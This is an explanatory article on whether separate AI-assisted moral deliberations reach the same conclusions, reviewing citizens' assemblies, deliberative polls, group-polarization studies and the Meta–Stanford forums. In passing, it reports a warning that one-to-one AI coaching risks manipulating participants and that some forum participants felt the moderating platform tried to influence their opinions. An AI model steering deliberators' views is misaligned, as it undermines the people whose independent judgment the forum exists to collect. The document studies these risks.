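# Do separate AI-assisted moral deliberations reach the same conclusions?

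## What parallel deliberation is and how agreement is measured

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh, with an open mind, the arguments and evidence for and against the options before them. It need not end in agreement. Governments, universities and companies have built forums for it, and some now hand part of the work to AI systems. In AI-assisted deliberation, people discuss or reflect with the help of an AI system that moderates, writes a common statement, asks questions or gives advice.

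Such systems make it cheaper to put one moral question to many groups, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying or whether people should be able to use chatbots for romantic relationships. Groups that discuss the same question without seeing one another's discussion or result are parallel deliberations. If they reach different answers, a government that follows the advice of one group is acting partly on which group it happened to convene. Agreement between the groups reduces that concern, though others remain. Checking whether groups agree requires a definition of agreement, and there are several, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same results.

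### Two kinds of forum

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, which Česnulaitytė wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares the main designs. The assemblies it covers had 90 members on average, who met for about 19 days over 11 months. Members first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and they can often ask for more witnesses. Trained facilitators then help them discuss the options, draft recommendations and vote on them, usually by majority. Many assemblies also publish a minority report. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion, among other subjects, and the government responded by calling a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause.

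Few forums are that large. Citizens' juries, which are shorter, with around 34 people and four days of meetings, are far more common, and organizers often call them assemblies too. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 716 deliberative processes of all designs in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants. *2025 review* (2026) reports that 58 citizens' assemblies were launched or completed in Germany in 2025.

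In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials and gathers for a weekend. Small groups with moderators prepare questions and put them to competing experts and politicians, and at the end everyone answers the original questionnaire again. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2007 poll in Sofia, for example, the share of participants who thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent.

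A deliberative poll records participants' individual answers before and after deliberation, so comparing two polls is largely arithmetic. An assembly instead produces a text, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in their evaluation of such forums for the OECD, describe as a collective view rather than a collection of individual ones. Two assemblies may adopt the same recommendation, one with 51 per cent support and the other with 95, and a reader who sees only the recommendations will count them as agreeing.

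### Three jobs for AI

Moderating comes closest to what a human chairperson does. At a forum that Meta held with Stanford in October 2023, small groups met by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform kept the queue of speakers, nudged people who had not volunteered to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil, moved the group through the agenda and helped it formulate questions for the experts. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the event, called the platform AI-moderated. That label covers a wide range of software, including functions as simple as keeping a queue.

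An AI system can also act as a mediator, drafting statements meant to win the endorsement of a whole group. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is one example. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) distinguish this role from managing live discussion. With an AI mediator, group members do not need to talk to one another. Each can write to the mediator alone, which Tessler and colleagues call caucus mediation.

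The remaining job is to question or advise participants one at a time, often before the group meets. Tessler and colleagues distinguish an assistant that helps a person learn about the topic and test assumptions from a coach that helps them put a view into words. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on contested United States policies. Some participants answered questions from an AI "Reflector", some reflected on their own, and a control group watched an irrelevant video. Everyone then joined a text discussion in groups of three, each arranged to include at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, after the reflection and after the discussion, so they could separate the effect of the AI's questions from the effect of the discussion.

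Each of these jobs gives an AI system a different way to affect a group's conclusion. A moderator influences who speaks and for how long. A mediator chooses the wording that people accept or reject, and an adviser can supply the reasons participants bring to the discussion. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching adds a risk of manipulation because it builds rapport. The jobs can also overlap, as when a human facilitator edits an AI system's draft before showing it to the group.

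### What makes deliberations parallel

Parallel forums predate AI-assisted deliberation. The Planning Cell, a German design from the 1970s, usually runs several panels of about 24 people side by side, and Česnulaitytė counts 57 such projects with 247 panels in total. Some of those projects gave each panel a different part of a larger problem, so their panels did not answer the same question. World Wide Views, which the Danish Board of Technology first used before the 2009 climate summit, fits the definition better. Groups of around 100 people in many countries meet on the same day, watch the same videos and vote on the same questions, with no discussion across borders. The 2015 round on climate and energy involved about 10,000 people in 76 panels.

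Keeping groups apart stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove anything else they have in common. Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues write that it "should be seen as four independent deliberations" because each country had its own sample and participants deliberated in their own language. But all four samples used the same platform and considered the same 38 proposals, with the same arguments for and against. If the briefing had left out an important objection, it would have been missing in all four countries. This matters in any forum because, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė point out, the organizing team picks the experts and the reading.

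Groups can also agree because they are drawn from the same public. Two random samples from one city start with nearly the same mix of opinions and have had the same newspapers and schooling, so it is not very surprising if they reach similar conclusions. A shared AI model has a similar effect. If one model advises every group and tends to raise the same considerations in the same order, the groups' agreement is weaker evidence than their number would suggest.

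Groups can also be parallel for only part of an event. In a deliberative poll, small groups talk separately but also meet in plenary sessions, where each hears the questions that others thought important. Tessler and colleagues sketch a scheme for 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters, so the tables would be parallel only during the first stage.

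### Spread within groups and spread between them

When participants give their opinions as numbers, variance provides a measure of disagreement. It is the average squared distance of the opinions from their mean. Within-group spread is the variance of opinions among the members of one group, averaged over groups. Between-group spread is the variance of the groups' average opinions. For groups of equal size the two add up exactly:

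total variance = average within-group variance + variance of group means

(With groups of unequal size, the larger groups must count for proportionally more in both terms.)

In this example, two groups of three people rate a policy from 0 (wholly wrong) to 10 (wholly right). Each group's members start at 2, 5 and 8. The mean is 5, the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, and their average is 6. Both groups have the same mean, so the between-group spread is 0. The groups then discuss the policy separately. The first row below shows the starting point, and the others show three ways the discussions could end.

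| | Group A | Group B | Within-group spread | Between-group spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus at different points | 3, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Consensus at the same point | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same average, no consensus | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, the members of each group agree completely after discussion and have good reason to think it settled the matter. Yet one group now leans against the policy and the other leans in favour. No participant could detect this split from inside their own group. A pollster who pooled all six answers would also miss it, because total variance fell from 6 to 4, which makes the public as a whole appear less divided than before.

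The groups that end at 5, 5, 5 also agree perfectly within each room, but here the rooms agree with each other too. The groups that end at 3, 6, 9 are the reverse of the second row, because their averages match exactly but their members disagree as much as they did at the start. Only one person in three holds the "group view" of 6. A report that two forums reached the same result could describe either case.

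In the example, both groups start with the same average, which is rare when groups are selected at random. If individual opinions in a large population have a variance of 6, the averages of random groups of three will have a variance of about 2 before anyone has spoken, compared with about 0.03 for random groups of 200. Experiments with very small groups therefore start with considerable between-group spread due to chance, so the useful measure is how much that spread changes from start to finish.

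### Four outcomes

Convergence means that between-group spread falls, so the groups end closer together than they began. A common shift means that the groups move in the same direction, whether or not they come closer together. Fragmentation means that the groups end at several different positions that their starting side does not predict. Polarization between groups means that groups that began on different sides move further apart.

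Suppose four groups start with averages of 4, 4, 6 and 6, so two lean slightly against the policy and two lean slightly in favour. Their between-group spread is 1.

| Outcome | Group 1 (from 4) | Group 2 (from 4) | Group 3 (from 6) | Group 4 (from 6) | Between-group spread at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Common shift | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Fragmentation | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
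| Polarization between groups | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The last two rows contain the same four numbers, so they have the same spread, but they differ in which group ended where. A group's starting side would have predicted its final side under polarization but not under fragmentation. The difference matters in practice because polarization suggests that the make-up of the groups was the cause, while fragmentation suggests something less visible, such as who spoke first. Readers can't tell the two apart if researchers publish only final averages.

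Polarization between groups is also easy to confuse with group polarization, an older term for when a group's average moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to. When this happens in two groups, they move apart if they started on opposite sides and shift in the same direction if they started on the same side.

Outcomes can occur together, and a common shift is often mistaken for convergence. At Meta's forum, the share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries: from 77.6 to 81.7 per cent in Brazil, from 65.8 to 74.6 in Spain, from 56.4 to 61.0 in Germany and from 49.8 to 54.4 in the United States. But the countries did not move closer to each other, as the standard deviation of the four figures, a measure of their spread, went from 10.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

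### Agreement on verdicts, on reasons and on the dispute itself

Two groups can reach the same verdict for largely unrelated reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish three kinds of agreement: normative consensus is agreement on which values should come first, epistemic consensus is agreement on what a policy would do, and preference consensus is agreement on what should be done.

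Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. "Pragmatists" put the local community first and wanted to keep the road because they thought it helped the community. "Preservationists" put the environment first and wanted the road closed because they thought it harmed the environment. "Optimists" also put the environment first but, like the Pragmatists, wanted to keep the road. They believed it would benefit the environment, for instance by leading tourists to care about the forest.

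Each camp can represent a separate deliberating group. The Pragmatist and Optimist groups agree on the verdict, but if a study showed that the road damages the forest, the Optimists would change their verdict and the Pragmatists would not. The Optimist and Preservationist groups disagree on the verdict, but the same study might lead them to agree. Scoring each group as for or against the road would count the first pair as agreeing and the second as disagreeing, but it would poorly predict how either pair would respond to new facts.

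Dryzek and Niemeyer add a further level, meta-consensus. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) briefly defines it as agreement about the nature of the issue, not necessarily about the outcome. Each kind of consensus has a counterpart at this level. People can accept that a value they rank low is legitimate, or that a belief they reject is reasonable to hold. They can also agree on which options are open and what the choice between them depends on.

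A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado shows that people can sign an agreement while still objecting to parts of it. Between 60 and 70 people took part, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The two sides disagreed about whether the subject was public health or morality. After months of meetings, they signed an agreement that prevention methods should suit the range of moral outlooks in a community. It provided for moral education in schools, which the activists still opposed, and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, which the Christians still opposed. Opinions on those two policies may hardly have changed, so a measure based on them could show little movement toward agreement.

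Meta-consensus is harder to measure than a verdict, but one part of it can be counted. A citizens' jury of twelve ranked five options for the Bloomfield Track, from sealing it with bitumen to closing it. If everyone agrees that the issue is how much access to allow, each person's ranking should have a single peak, meaning that options become less attractive the further they lie from the favourite. A juror who ranks closure first and sealing second must be judging by something else. The share of single-peaked rankings therefore gives a rough indication of whether people see the same question, and researchers could compute it for each of several parallel groups. It is only rough because people can come to see a different question, as these jurors did. By the end they saw a choice between closing the road and keeping it in any form, and seven of the twelve wanted it closed, whereas at the start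 no option had been the first choice of more than four.

Niemeyer and Dryzek also propose a check on how verdicts connect to reasons, which they call inter-subjective rationality. People should tend to agree on what to do if, and only if, they agree on the relevant reasons. This check helps to interpret a split between parallel groups. If two groups reach opposite verdicts because they ranked the values differently, their disagreement is intelligible. If they cite the same considerations with the same weights and still reach opposite verdicts, the cause more likely lies in the process, perhaps in a dominant speaker or in the wording of a draft.

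### Moral questions have no answer key

Suppose several groups estimate the height of a tower, and each group's final average is the sum of the true height, an error all the groups share, and an error specific to that group. The spread between groups reflects only the group-specific errors, because the true height and the shared error affect every average equally. With enough groups, the specific errors tend to cancel, so we can estimate the shared error by measuring the tower and subtracting its height from the average across groups. We have no such measurement for a moral question, so we can't separate the right answer, if there is one, from the shared error. If ten groups all end at an average of 8, they may have followed the better argument or the same slanted briefing.

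The forums described here face this difficulty constantly because organizers choose them for questions of this kind. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist that lists "no clear 'right' answers" as one sign that an issue suits public deliberation. Moral questions have factual parts, such as whether a road harms a forest, and a group can be shown to be wrong about those. But there is no such test for how to weigh the forest against the village. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that the content of a consensus is hard to judge except by the procedure that produced it, that is, by whether anyone made threats, whether people spoke freely, and whether they agreed because of pressure to conform. Niemeyer and Dryzek go further and advise against claiming that deliberation finds the "right" decision.

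Some philosophers would set a standard through idealization, asking what people would judge with full information, sound reasoning and ample time. Nobody has observed a judgment made under those conditions, so it cannot be used to check an actual group's verdict. Disagreement is somewhat more informative. If a moral question has a single right answer and two parallel groups reach incompatible verdicts, at least one group is mistaken, though the scores do not show which. The procedure both groups followed can therefore lead to a mistake.

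## Mixed groups, like-minded groups and moral dilemmas

Psychologists and political scientists were measuring how discussion changes groups long before AI could assist them. Their results are the baseline for AI-assisted deliberation, because a researcher who finds that AI-assisted groups converge needs to know whether the same groups would have converged without the AI. The baseline is disputed, since some experiments show groups moving to extremes and away from each other, while others show hardly any consistent movement. The makeup of the groups seems to account for a good part of the difference, and the rules of the discussion probably account for some of the rest.

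### Why groups might go to extremes

Group polarization, in which a group moves further toward the side it already favors, became known outside psychology largely through the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, called it a striking statistical regularity, and he later called it a law. The first evidence came from male graduate students of industrial management, who answered questions about how much risk to accept. Twelve of the thirteen groups took more risk after discussion, and the members' private opinions shifted as well. Other questions, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, reliably made groups more cautious. The shifts were largest where members started far from the middle of the scale. A view counts as extreme in this research only because it is near one end of the researcher's scale, so a group that moves from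 7 to 9 in its condemnation of slavery has polarized too.

Sunstein gives two main explanations. One is that a like-minded group has a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose each of three people knows two arguments for a policy and one against it, and so mildly favours it. If their arguments in favour are all different but their objection is the same, pooling them gives each person six arguments for the policy and one against. All three now have reason to favour it more strongly, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. If they instead shared the same two arguments in favour and each had a different objection, they would have two arguments for the policy and three against, and the result would reverse.

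The other explanation is that members compare themselves with one another. People like to think of themselves as fairly bold or firmly committed to fairness, and want others to think so too, but they can't tell how bold or committed they are until they hear the rest of the group. Those who find they are less so than the others shift their positions to match, which moves the average. In one experiment, people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. Sunstein points out that this result doesn't show which explanation is right, since another person's position can also be evidence about what is right. Plain conformity is a poor explanation because it would draw members towards their average without moving it.

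The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the pool of arguments is the problem, a balanced briefing should help because it adds the missing ones. It should help less if people are adjusting their positions to look good, in which case an organizer would do better to stop members from announcing their positions. Sunstein also says that a shared identity, such as party membership, strengthens the effect, and that groups split evenly between two opposing camps tend to become less extreme if their members are somewhat flexible.

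Sunstein observes that groups that polarize in opposite directions may end up very far apart, even if they began close together. This can happen even with randomly selected groups if they are small. Suppose a public's opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 average 6, with a standard deviation of 3. About 28 per cent of random groups of three will start with an average below the midpoint of 5, against about 12 per cent of groups of twelve and almost no groups of 100. If every group then moved further to its own side, the groups of three would split into two camps, even though the public they came from leans one way overall, while almost all the groups of 100 would move in the same direction.

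### Boulder, Colorado Springs and the mock juries

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports a 2005 experiment in Colorado with 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group came from a single city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative.

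The researchers found that opinions within the groups drew together while the gap between the cities grew. In the terms used for parallel groups, this is polarization between groups, and it is the clearest case in this literature. But the sample was small, and all three issues divide American liberals from conservatives, so members of a group probably felt that they were on the same side. No group mixed people from the two cities, so the experiment shows what happened in like-minded groups but not whether mixed ones would have behaved differently.

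Juries are a useful comparison because their members do not choose one another. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service, who decided how much a defendant should pay in punitive damages. A jury's award was systematically higher than the amount its median member had favoured before the discussion. The researchers think this happened because arguments for a high award are more persuasive than arguments for a low one.

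That is a common shift. However, individual jurors' awards were already erratic, and *Deliberating about Dollars* reports that deliberation made awards even more erratic. When jurors rated the severity of the punishment on a scale instead of naming a sum, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. The finding about erratic awards concerns spread between groups, or how much the outcome depends on the jury. Measuring punishment in dollars may exaggerate this spread, because an award has no upper limit and a few very large figures can dominate the results.

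### Twenty-one deliberative polls

The main evidence on the other side comes from deliberative polls. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, uses data from 21 of them, eleven in the United States, five in Britain and the rest elsewhere. The 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups and considered 139 policy issues. Each group's opinions on one issue counted as a single observation, for a total of 2,601. Fishkin, one of the researchers, devised deliberative polling.

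They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated two main quantities for each pair:

homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

Here "side" is +1 if the group's average started above the midpoint of 0.5, and −1 if it started below. A positive polarization score means the group moved towards the extreme it was already nearer to, and a negative score means it moved the other way, which the researchers call moderation. They also measured "domination", the whole group's movement towards the initial opinions of its male, better-educated or richer members.

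All three effects were close to zero. Homogenization averaged 0.013, and opinions drew together in 59.5 per cent of pairs. In a group of twenty with a standard deviation of 0.245, homogenization would be 0.015 if just two members, one on each side of the average, moved 0.1 closer to it. Polarization averaged −0.022, a slight moderation, and only 45.4 per cent of pairs polarized. Groups moved towards their advantaged members in 45 to 48 per cent of pairs, depending on which advantage the researchers considered.

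The average participant's opinion on an issue moved by 0.203, a fifth of the scale, but many of these changes cancelled each other out. Luskin and colleagues argue that pressure to fit in would have produced homogenization, polarization and domination in most groups, whereas weighing arguments on their merits would produce each about half the time. They conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. The data are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if people had changed their minds for no good reason and in no particular direction. Some of the moderation may not reflect a change of mind, because a group that scores far from the midpoint partly by luck will tend to score nearer to it the next time it answers.

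The study measured spread within groups and the direction in which each group's average moved, but not spread between groups, which can grow even when polarization scores are low. For example, if one group moves from 0.6 to 0.5 and another stays at 0.8, their average polarization score is −0.05, which counts as moderation, but the distance between them grows from 0.2 to 0.3. The groups were also only partly parallel, because the study included plenary sessions.

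Luskin and Fishkin, with the political theorists Christian List and Iain McLean, also looked for one part of meta-consensus in data from deliberative polls, using single-peaked rankings like those of the Bloomfield Track jury. After deliberation, participants came closer to ranking the options along one common dimension. The change was greater on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the best option generally did not grow, so it doesn't explain the change. The analysis treated each poll's participants as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the small groups settled on the same dimension.

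### Make-up or rules?

The Colorado groups differed from those in deliberative polls in more than one way. They were like-minded, whereas organizers of deliberative polls assign people to groups at random. Sunstein suggested in 2000 that the setting of a poll, including its briefing materials, kept Fishkin's groups from systematically polarizing. Luskin and colleagues add that polls do not ask groups for a joint decision and discourage members from announcing their positions or voting by show of hands. They argue that a group that has to agree will naturally look more homogeneous afterwards.

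A set of American town hall meetings makes it possible to separate some of these factors. On 26 June 2010, the organization AmericaSpeaks gathered nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. Within each city, participants were randomly assigned to tables of about ten, so some tables were more liberal than others by chance. Every table had a trained moderator and the same briefing, which organizations on the left and right helped prepare. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the event about six ways to reduce the deficit, including higher taxes on the rich and cuts to defence.

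People moved towards the politics of their table, so someone who sat among conservatives ended up more conservative than a similar person who sat among liberals. But conservatives at conservative tables did not shift especially far to the right, nor did liberals at liberal tables shift especially far to the left, although the law of group polarization predicts that they would. The results would fit a simpler process in which each member moves part of the way towards the average of the others, which reduces the spread within a table and leaves its average unchanged. The same pattern appeared at a meeting on health care in California in 2007.

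More importantly for parallel groups, the surveys also showed that changes of opinion on particular policies clustered by table, even after the researchers allowed for left–right politics. For example, people tended to warm to a federal sales tax if their tablemates did, whatever their politics. The researchers took this as a sign that people were responding to arguments. As further evidence, they found that among people who thought the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards spending cuts and conservatives towards taxing the rich.

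When ten people change their minds independently, most of the changes cancel out in the table's average, but when they change together, the average moves, and it can move in different directions at different tables. Mild fragmentation was therefore possible even with good briefing and moderation. The researchers measured how strongly members of the same table moved together but did not report the spread of the tables' final averages, so it is unknown how far the tables diverged.

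Most of these tables were politically mixed, which leaves open whether rules and moderators would restrain a group in which everyone agrees. Experiments on like-minded groups by political scientists in Finland suggest that they can. Members who talked freely became more extreme, but those who had discussion rules and a facilitator did not. The rules and the facilitator were tested together, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. The experiments measured how far members' opinions moved, which is only indirect evidence about the distance between opposing groups. Still, if the same held in Colorado, a facilitator and a set of rules would have kept Boulder and Colorado Springs from moving so far apart.

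### Strangers with two minutes to agree

Moral questions may leave less room for compromise than policies such as a sales tax. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) tested some hard moral questions with very little of the structure of a deliberative poll. The final data covered 3,288 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Each person rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. Then people in neighbouring rows formed groups of three and had up to two minutes to discuss each case. They wrote down a rating if they agreed on one and an X if they didn't. The speakers told them there was no advantage in agreeing. In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the cases again alone.

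The Buenos Aires audience judged four cases. In the first, two adult siblings have protected sex once and keep it secret. In the second, parents in hiding smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family. In the third, a couple ends a pregnancy in the 20th week, where this is legal and safe. In the fourth, researchers delete an AI program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to. The Vancouver audience judged the AI case and one about a company that lets parents choose their child's traits. Between 34 and 56 per cent of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the case.

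About 73 per cent of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended in consensus, judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests. Groups were more likely to agree the closer together their members had started. Agreement was also more common when the members with the lowest and highest ratings were unsure of themselves and the one in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with middling ratings "confident grays". They are not rare, since 29 per cent of people who gave a rating of exactly 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more.

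The researchers compared two accounts of how a group of three reaches agreement. Either two people with similar views win over the third, or the person in the middle mediates between the extremes. Majority pressure should work best in lopsided groups, such as one with initial ratings of 0, 9 and 10, and mediation in balanced ones, such as 0, 5 and 10. Balanced groups did agree more often, though the effect was small in Buenos Aires and part of it may have been a statistical artefact. The middle person's rating also had the most influence on the group's rating, especially when that person was confident. When the two people at the extremes later rated the case alone, they moved towards each other's initial positions only if their group had agreed.

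Groups polarized, meaning their average moved away from the midpoint, in 41.1 per cent of discussions, and moved towards it in 42.5 per cent. Movements towards the midpoint were larger, averaging 1.49 points against 1.11. The net movement was about 0.18 points towards the midpoint, or 0.018 on the 0-to-1 scale that Luskin and colleagues used. Their figure was 0.022. Strangers with two minutes, no briefing and no moderator therefore polarized no more than participants in a weekend-long deliberative poll. This suggests that a mixed group may be enough to prevent group polarization on average, even without briefing or moderation.

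Neither figure proves that discussion makes people more moderate. Navajas and colleagues also had 98 students rate the same cases twice, with an unrelated quiz in between. Low ratings rose by 0.27 points and high ones fell by 0.15, so asking again without any discussion moves answers towards the middle by a similar amount. But discussion clearly had some effect, because 45.5 per cent of the people with extreme views who had talked to others changed their rating, compared with only 12.8 per cent of the students with extreme views.

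The published figures also give a rough idea of the spread between groups, which the study did not set out to measure. The table gives standard deviations for the four Buenos Aires cases. The second column is the first divided by the square root of three, which is how much the averages of random groups of three would vary before any discussion.

| Case | Individuals before | Averages of random trios before | Ratings of groups that agreed | Individuals after |
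|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Crying baby | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Abortion | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| AI program | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

In every case, the ratings that groups agreed on were more spread out than the starting averages of random groups would have been. The difference is large on abortion, with a standard deviation of 3.5 against 2.3. Selection explains some of this, because groups whose members already agreed were the most likely to give a rating, and many of those groups had members who all started at 0 or all started at 10. The influence of the middle person probably explains some of the rest. For example, a group that starts at 0, 1 and 10 has an average of 3.7, and a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3. If each group adopts its middle member's view, they end at 1 and 9.

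The last column is not affected by that kind of selection, because it does not depend on whether a group agreed. In three of the four cases, all but the crying baby, individuals were more spread out after discussion than before. If discussion drew the members of each group closer together, as the high rate of consensus suggests, the between-group part of the total variance must have grown, so the groups moved further apart on those three cases. A direct calculation from the individual data would be better than this inference, but it suggests that mixed groups could avoid group polarization on average and still move further apart from one another, because much depends on who happens to hold the middle position in each group.

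### Do groups judge dilemmas differently from individuals?

Parallel groups could also shift in the same direction for a reason unrelated to their members' initial leanings. In some moral dilemmas, such as the crying baby, the act that saves the most people violates a strong moral norm. Psychologists call an answer utilitarian if it favours the best overall outcome and deontological if it respects the norm. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) reports that judgments groups reached by consensus were more utilitarian than those of individuals. The research was part of a doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), which describes one experiment with face-to-face groups and one online.

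Discussion did not change the judgments people made alone, according to the article's highlights, which appear in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), so people had consented to a group verdict they did not necessarily hold. Groups were also less stressed than individuals after responding to the dilemmas, possibly because being in a group eases the distress of approving a harmful act. If so, parallel groups could all agree on the utilitarian answer because they were groups, and the number that agreed would not strengthen the case for it. However, the reported comparison is between groups and individuals, and does not show how much one group's verdict differed from another's.

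Researchers have since disagreed about what the shift is and whether it exists. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a computational model to separate three possible causes: more attention to consequences, less attention to moral norms, and less reluctance to act at all. Groups differed from individuals only in paying more attention to consequences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) is among the studies that have looked for the same effect in groups of language models.

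Two preregistered studies found evidence against a utilitarian shift. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar describes participants who judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They rated whether the utilitarian and deontological options were each morally acceptable and whether each was morally required. In groups, people rated both options as more acceptable and less required. This looks like a search for common ground, since someone who thinks an act is a duty and someone who has doubts about it may both accept that it is allowed. If parallel groups all compromise in this way, they will appear to converge, but on a weaker claim than many of their members began with.

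Germar also found that groups tended to move towards the extreme favoured by their own majority, and that members' later individual judgments changed. Both findings contrast with the results of Keshmirian and colleagues. A utilitarian shift would move all groups in the same direction, whereas movement towards each group's majority would drive groups with opposite majorities apart. If the change lasted, their members would carry that difference into their later individual judgments. The dilemmas and questions differed between the studies, which may explain some of the conflict. For example, asking only whether an act is acceptable could make a general rise in acceptability look like a shift towards utilitarianism.

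### When the choice costs money

Participants give up nothing when they answer moral dilemmas. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, used a three-round "dictator game", in which people decide how to divide money and the recipient has no say. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a three-round experiment of this kind, in which 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Some groups were like-minded, and others mixed selfish and generous people. Some had to decide unanimously, while in others the median proposal won.

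Discussion moved decisions towards a fair division in both selfish and generous groups and under both voting rules, whereas Sunstein's law predicts that selfish groups will become more selfish and generous groups more generous. Selfish people in mixed groups changed the most, giving up more of the money they had wanted to keep, while generous people kept slightly more than before. Like-minded groups that start on opposite sides should converge if both move towards the same idea of fairness. The published summary doesn't show whether they did, because it gives the direction of movement but no figures for spread within or between groups.

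The moderation disappeared when people made decisions alone again, much as the utilitarian shift did. Sunstein distinguishes a change in what a group decides from a change in what its members privately think, and here only the group's decision changed. An assembly's recommendations record group decisions, so several assemblies might make the same recommendations even though their members privately disagree as much as before. People do not always return to their original views after discussion, however. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira et al. found that discussing how to distribute money shifted people's own preferences towards equality more than thinking about the question alone did. They attribute most of the change to a sense of belonging to the group, especially among people who stood to lose from an equal division. Persuasion and comparison with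 others seemed to matter more for people whose own payment was not at stake.

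## One question put to several publics

Most of the groups compared so far came from a single public. Groups in Brazil and Germany differ much more from each other, because their members speak different languages, follow different news and have lived under different governments. If such groups still reach the same conclusion, nothing peculiar to one country can explain it, though a shared briefing or moderator might.

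### The Stanford and Meta forums

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab have run the longest series of this kind. Their first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, was the one in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In October 2024, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) calls that event "five independent deliberations". In November 2025 they held two forums in India and the United States, one on AI agents and the other on AI glasses and similar devices.

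According to Meta's overview of the forums, participants meet by video in groups of eight to ten. Stanford's platform acts as chairperson, managing the agenda and the queue of speakers. The platform does not draft a common statement, and each participant fills in the final questionnaire alone.

The 2025 forum on AI glasses added a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 56.5 per cent of the American participants used it. Over 90 per cent of them agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20 per cent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. If it did, the effect could be the same in every country, since they all use the same platform.

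The control groups help to separate the effect of the forum from everything else that happened between the two questionnaires. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country and asked who would be interested in taking part. It assigned some of the interested people to the forum and others to a control group, which answered both questionnaires but received no briefing and joined no discussion. The estimated effect of the forum is then:

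effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, German participants rated the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible "even if the user is not informed" at 2.76 out of 10 before the forum and 2.07 after it. The German controls' rating also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02. The two declines differ by only 0.19, which could easily be chance, so the participants' lower rating is not clear evidence that deliberation had an effect.

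The controls do not perfectly match the participants. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to the forum became participants, whereas 74 per cent of the controls completed the second questionnaire, so the participants may have been unusually keen. In Germany, Chang and colleagues found that participants and controls differed on 13 of 36 proposals before deliberation began.

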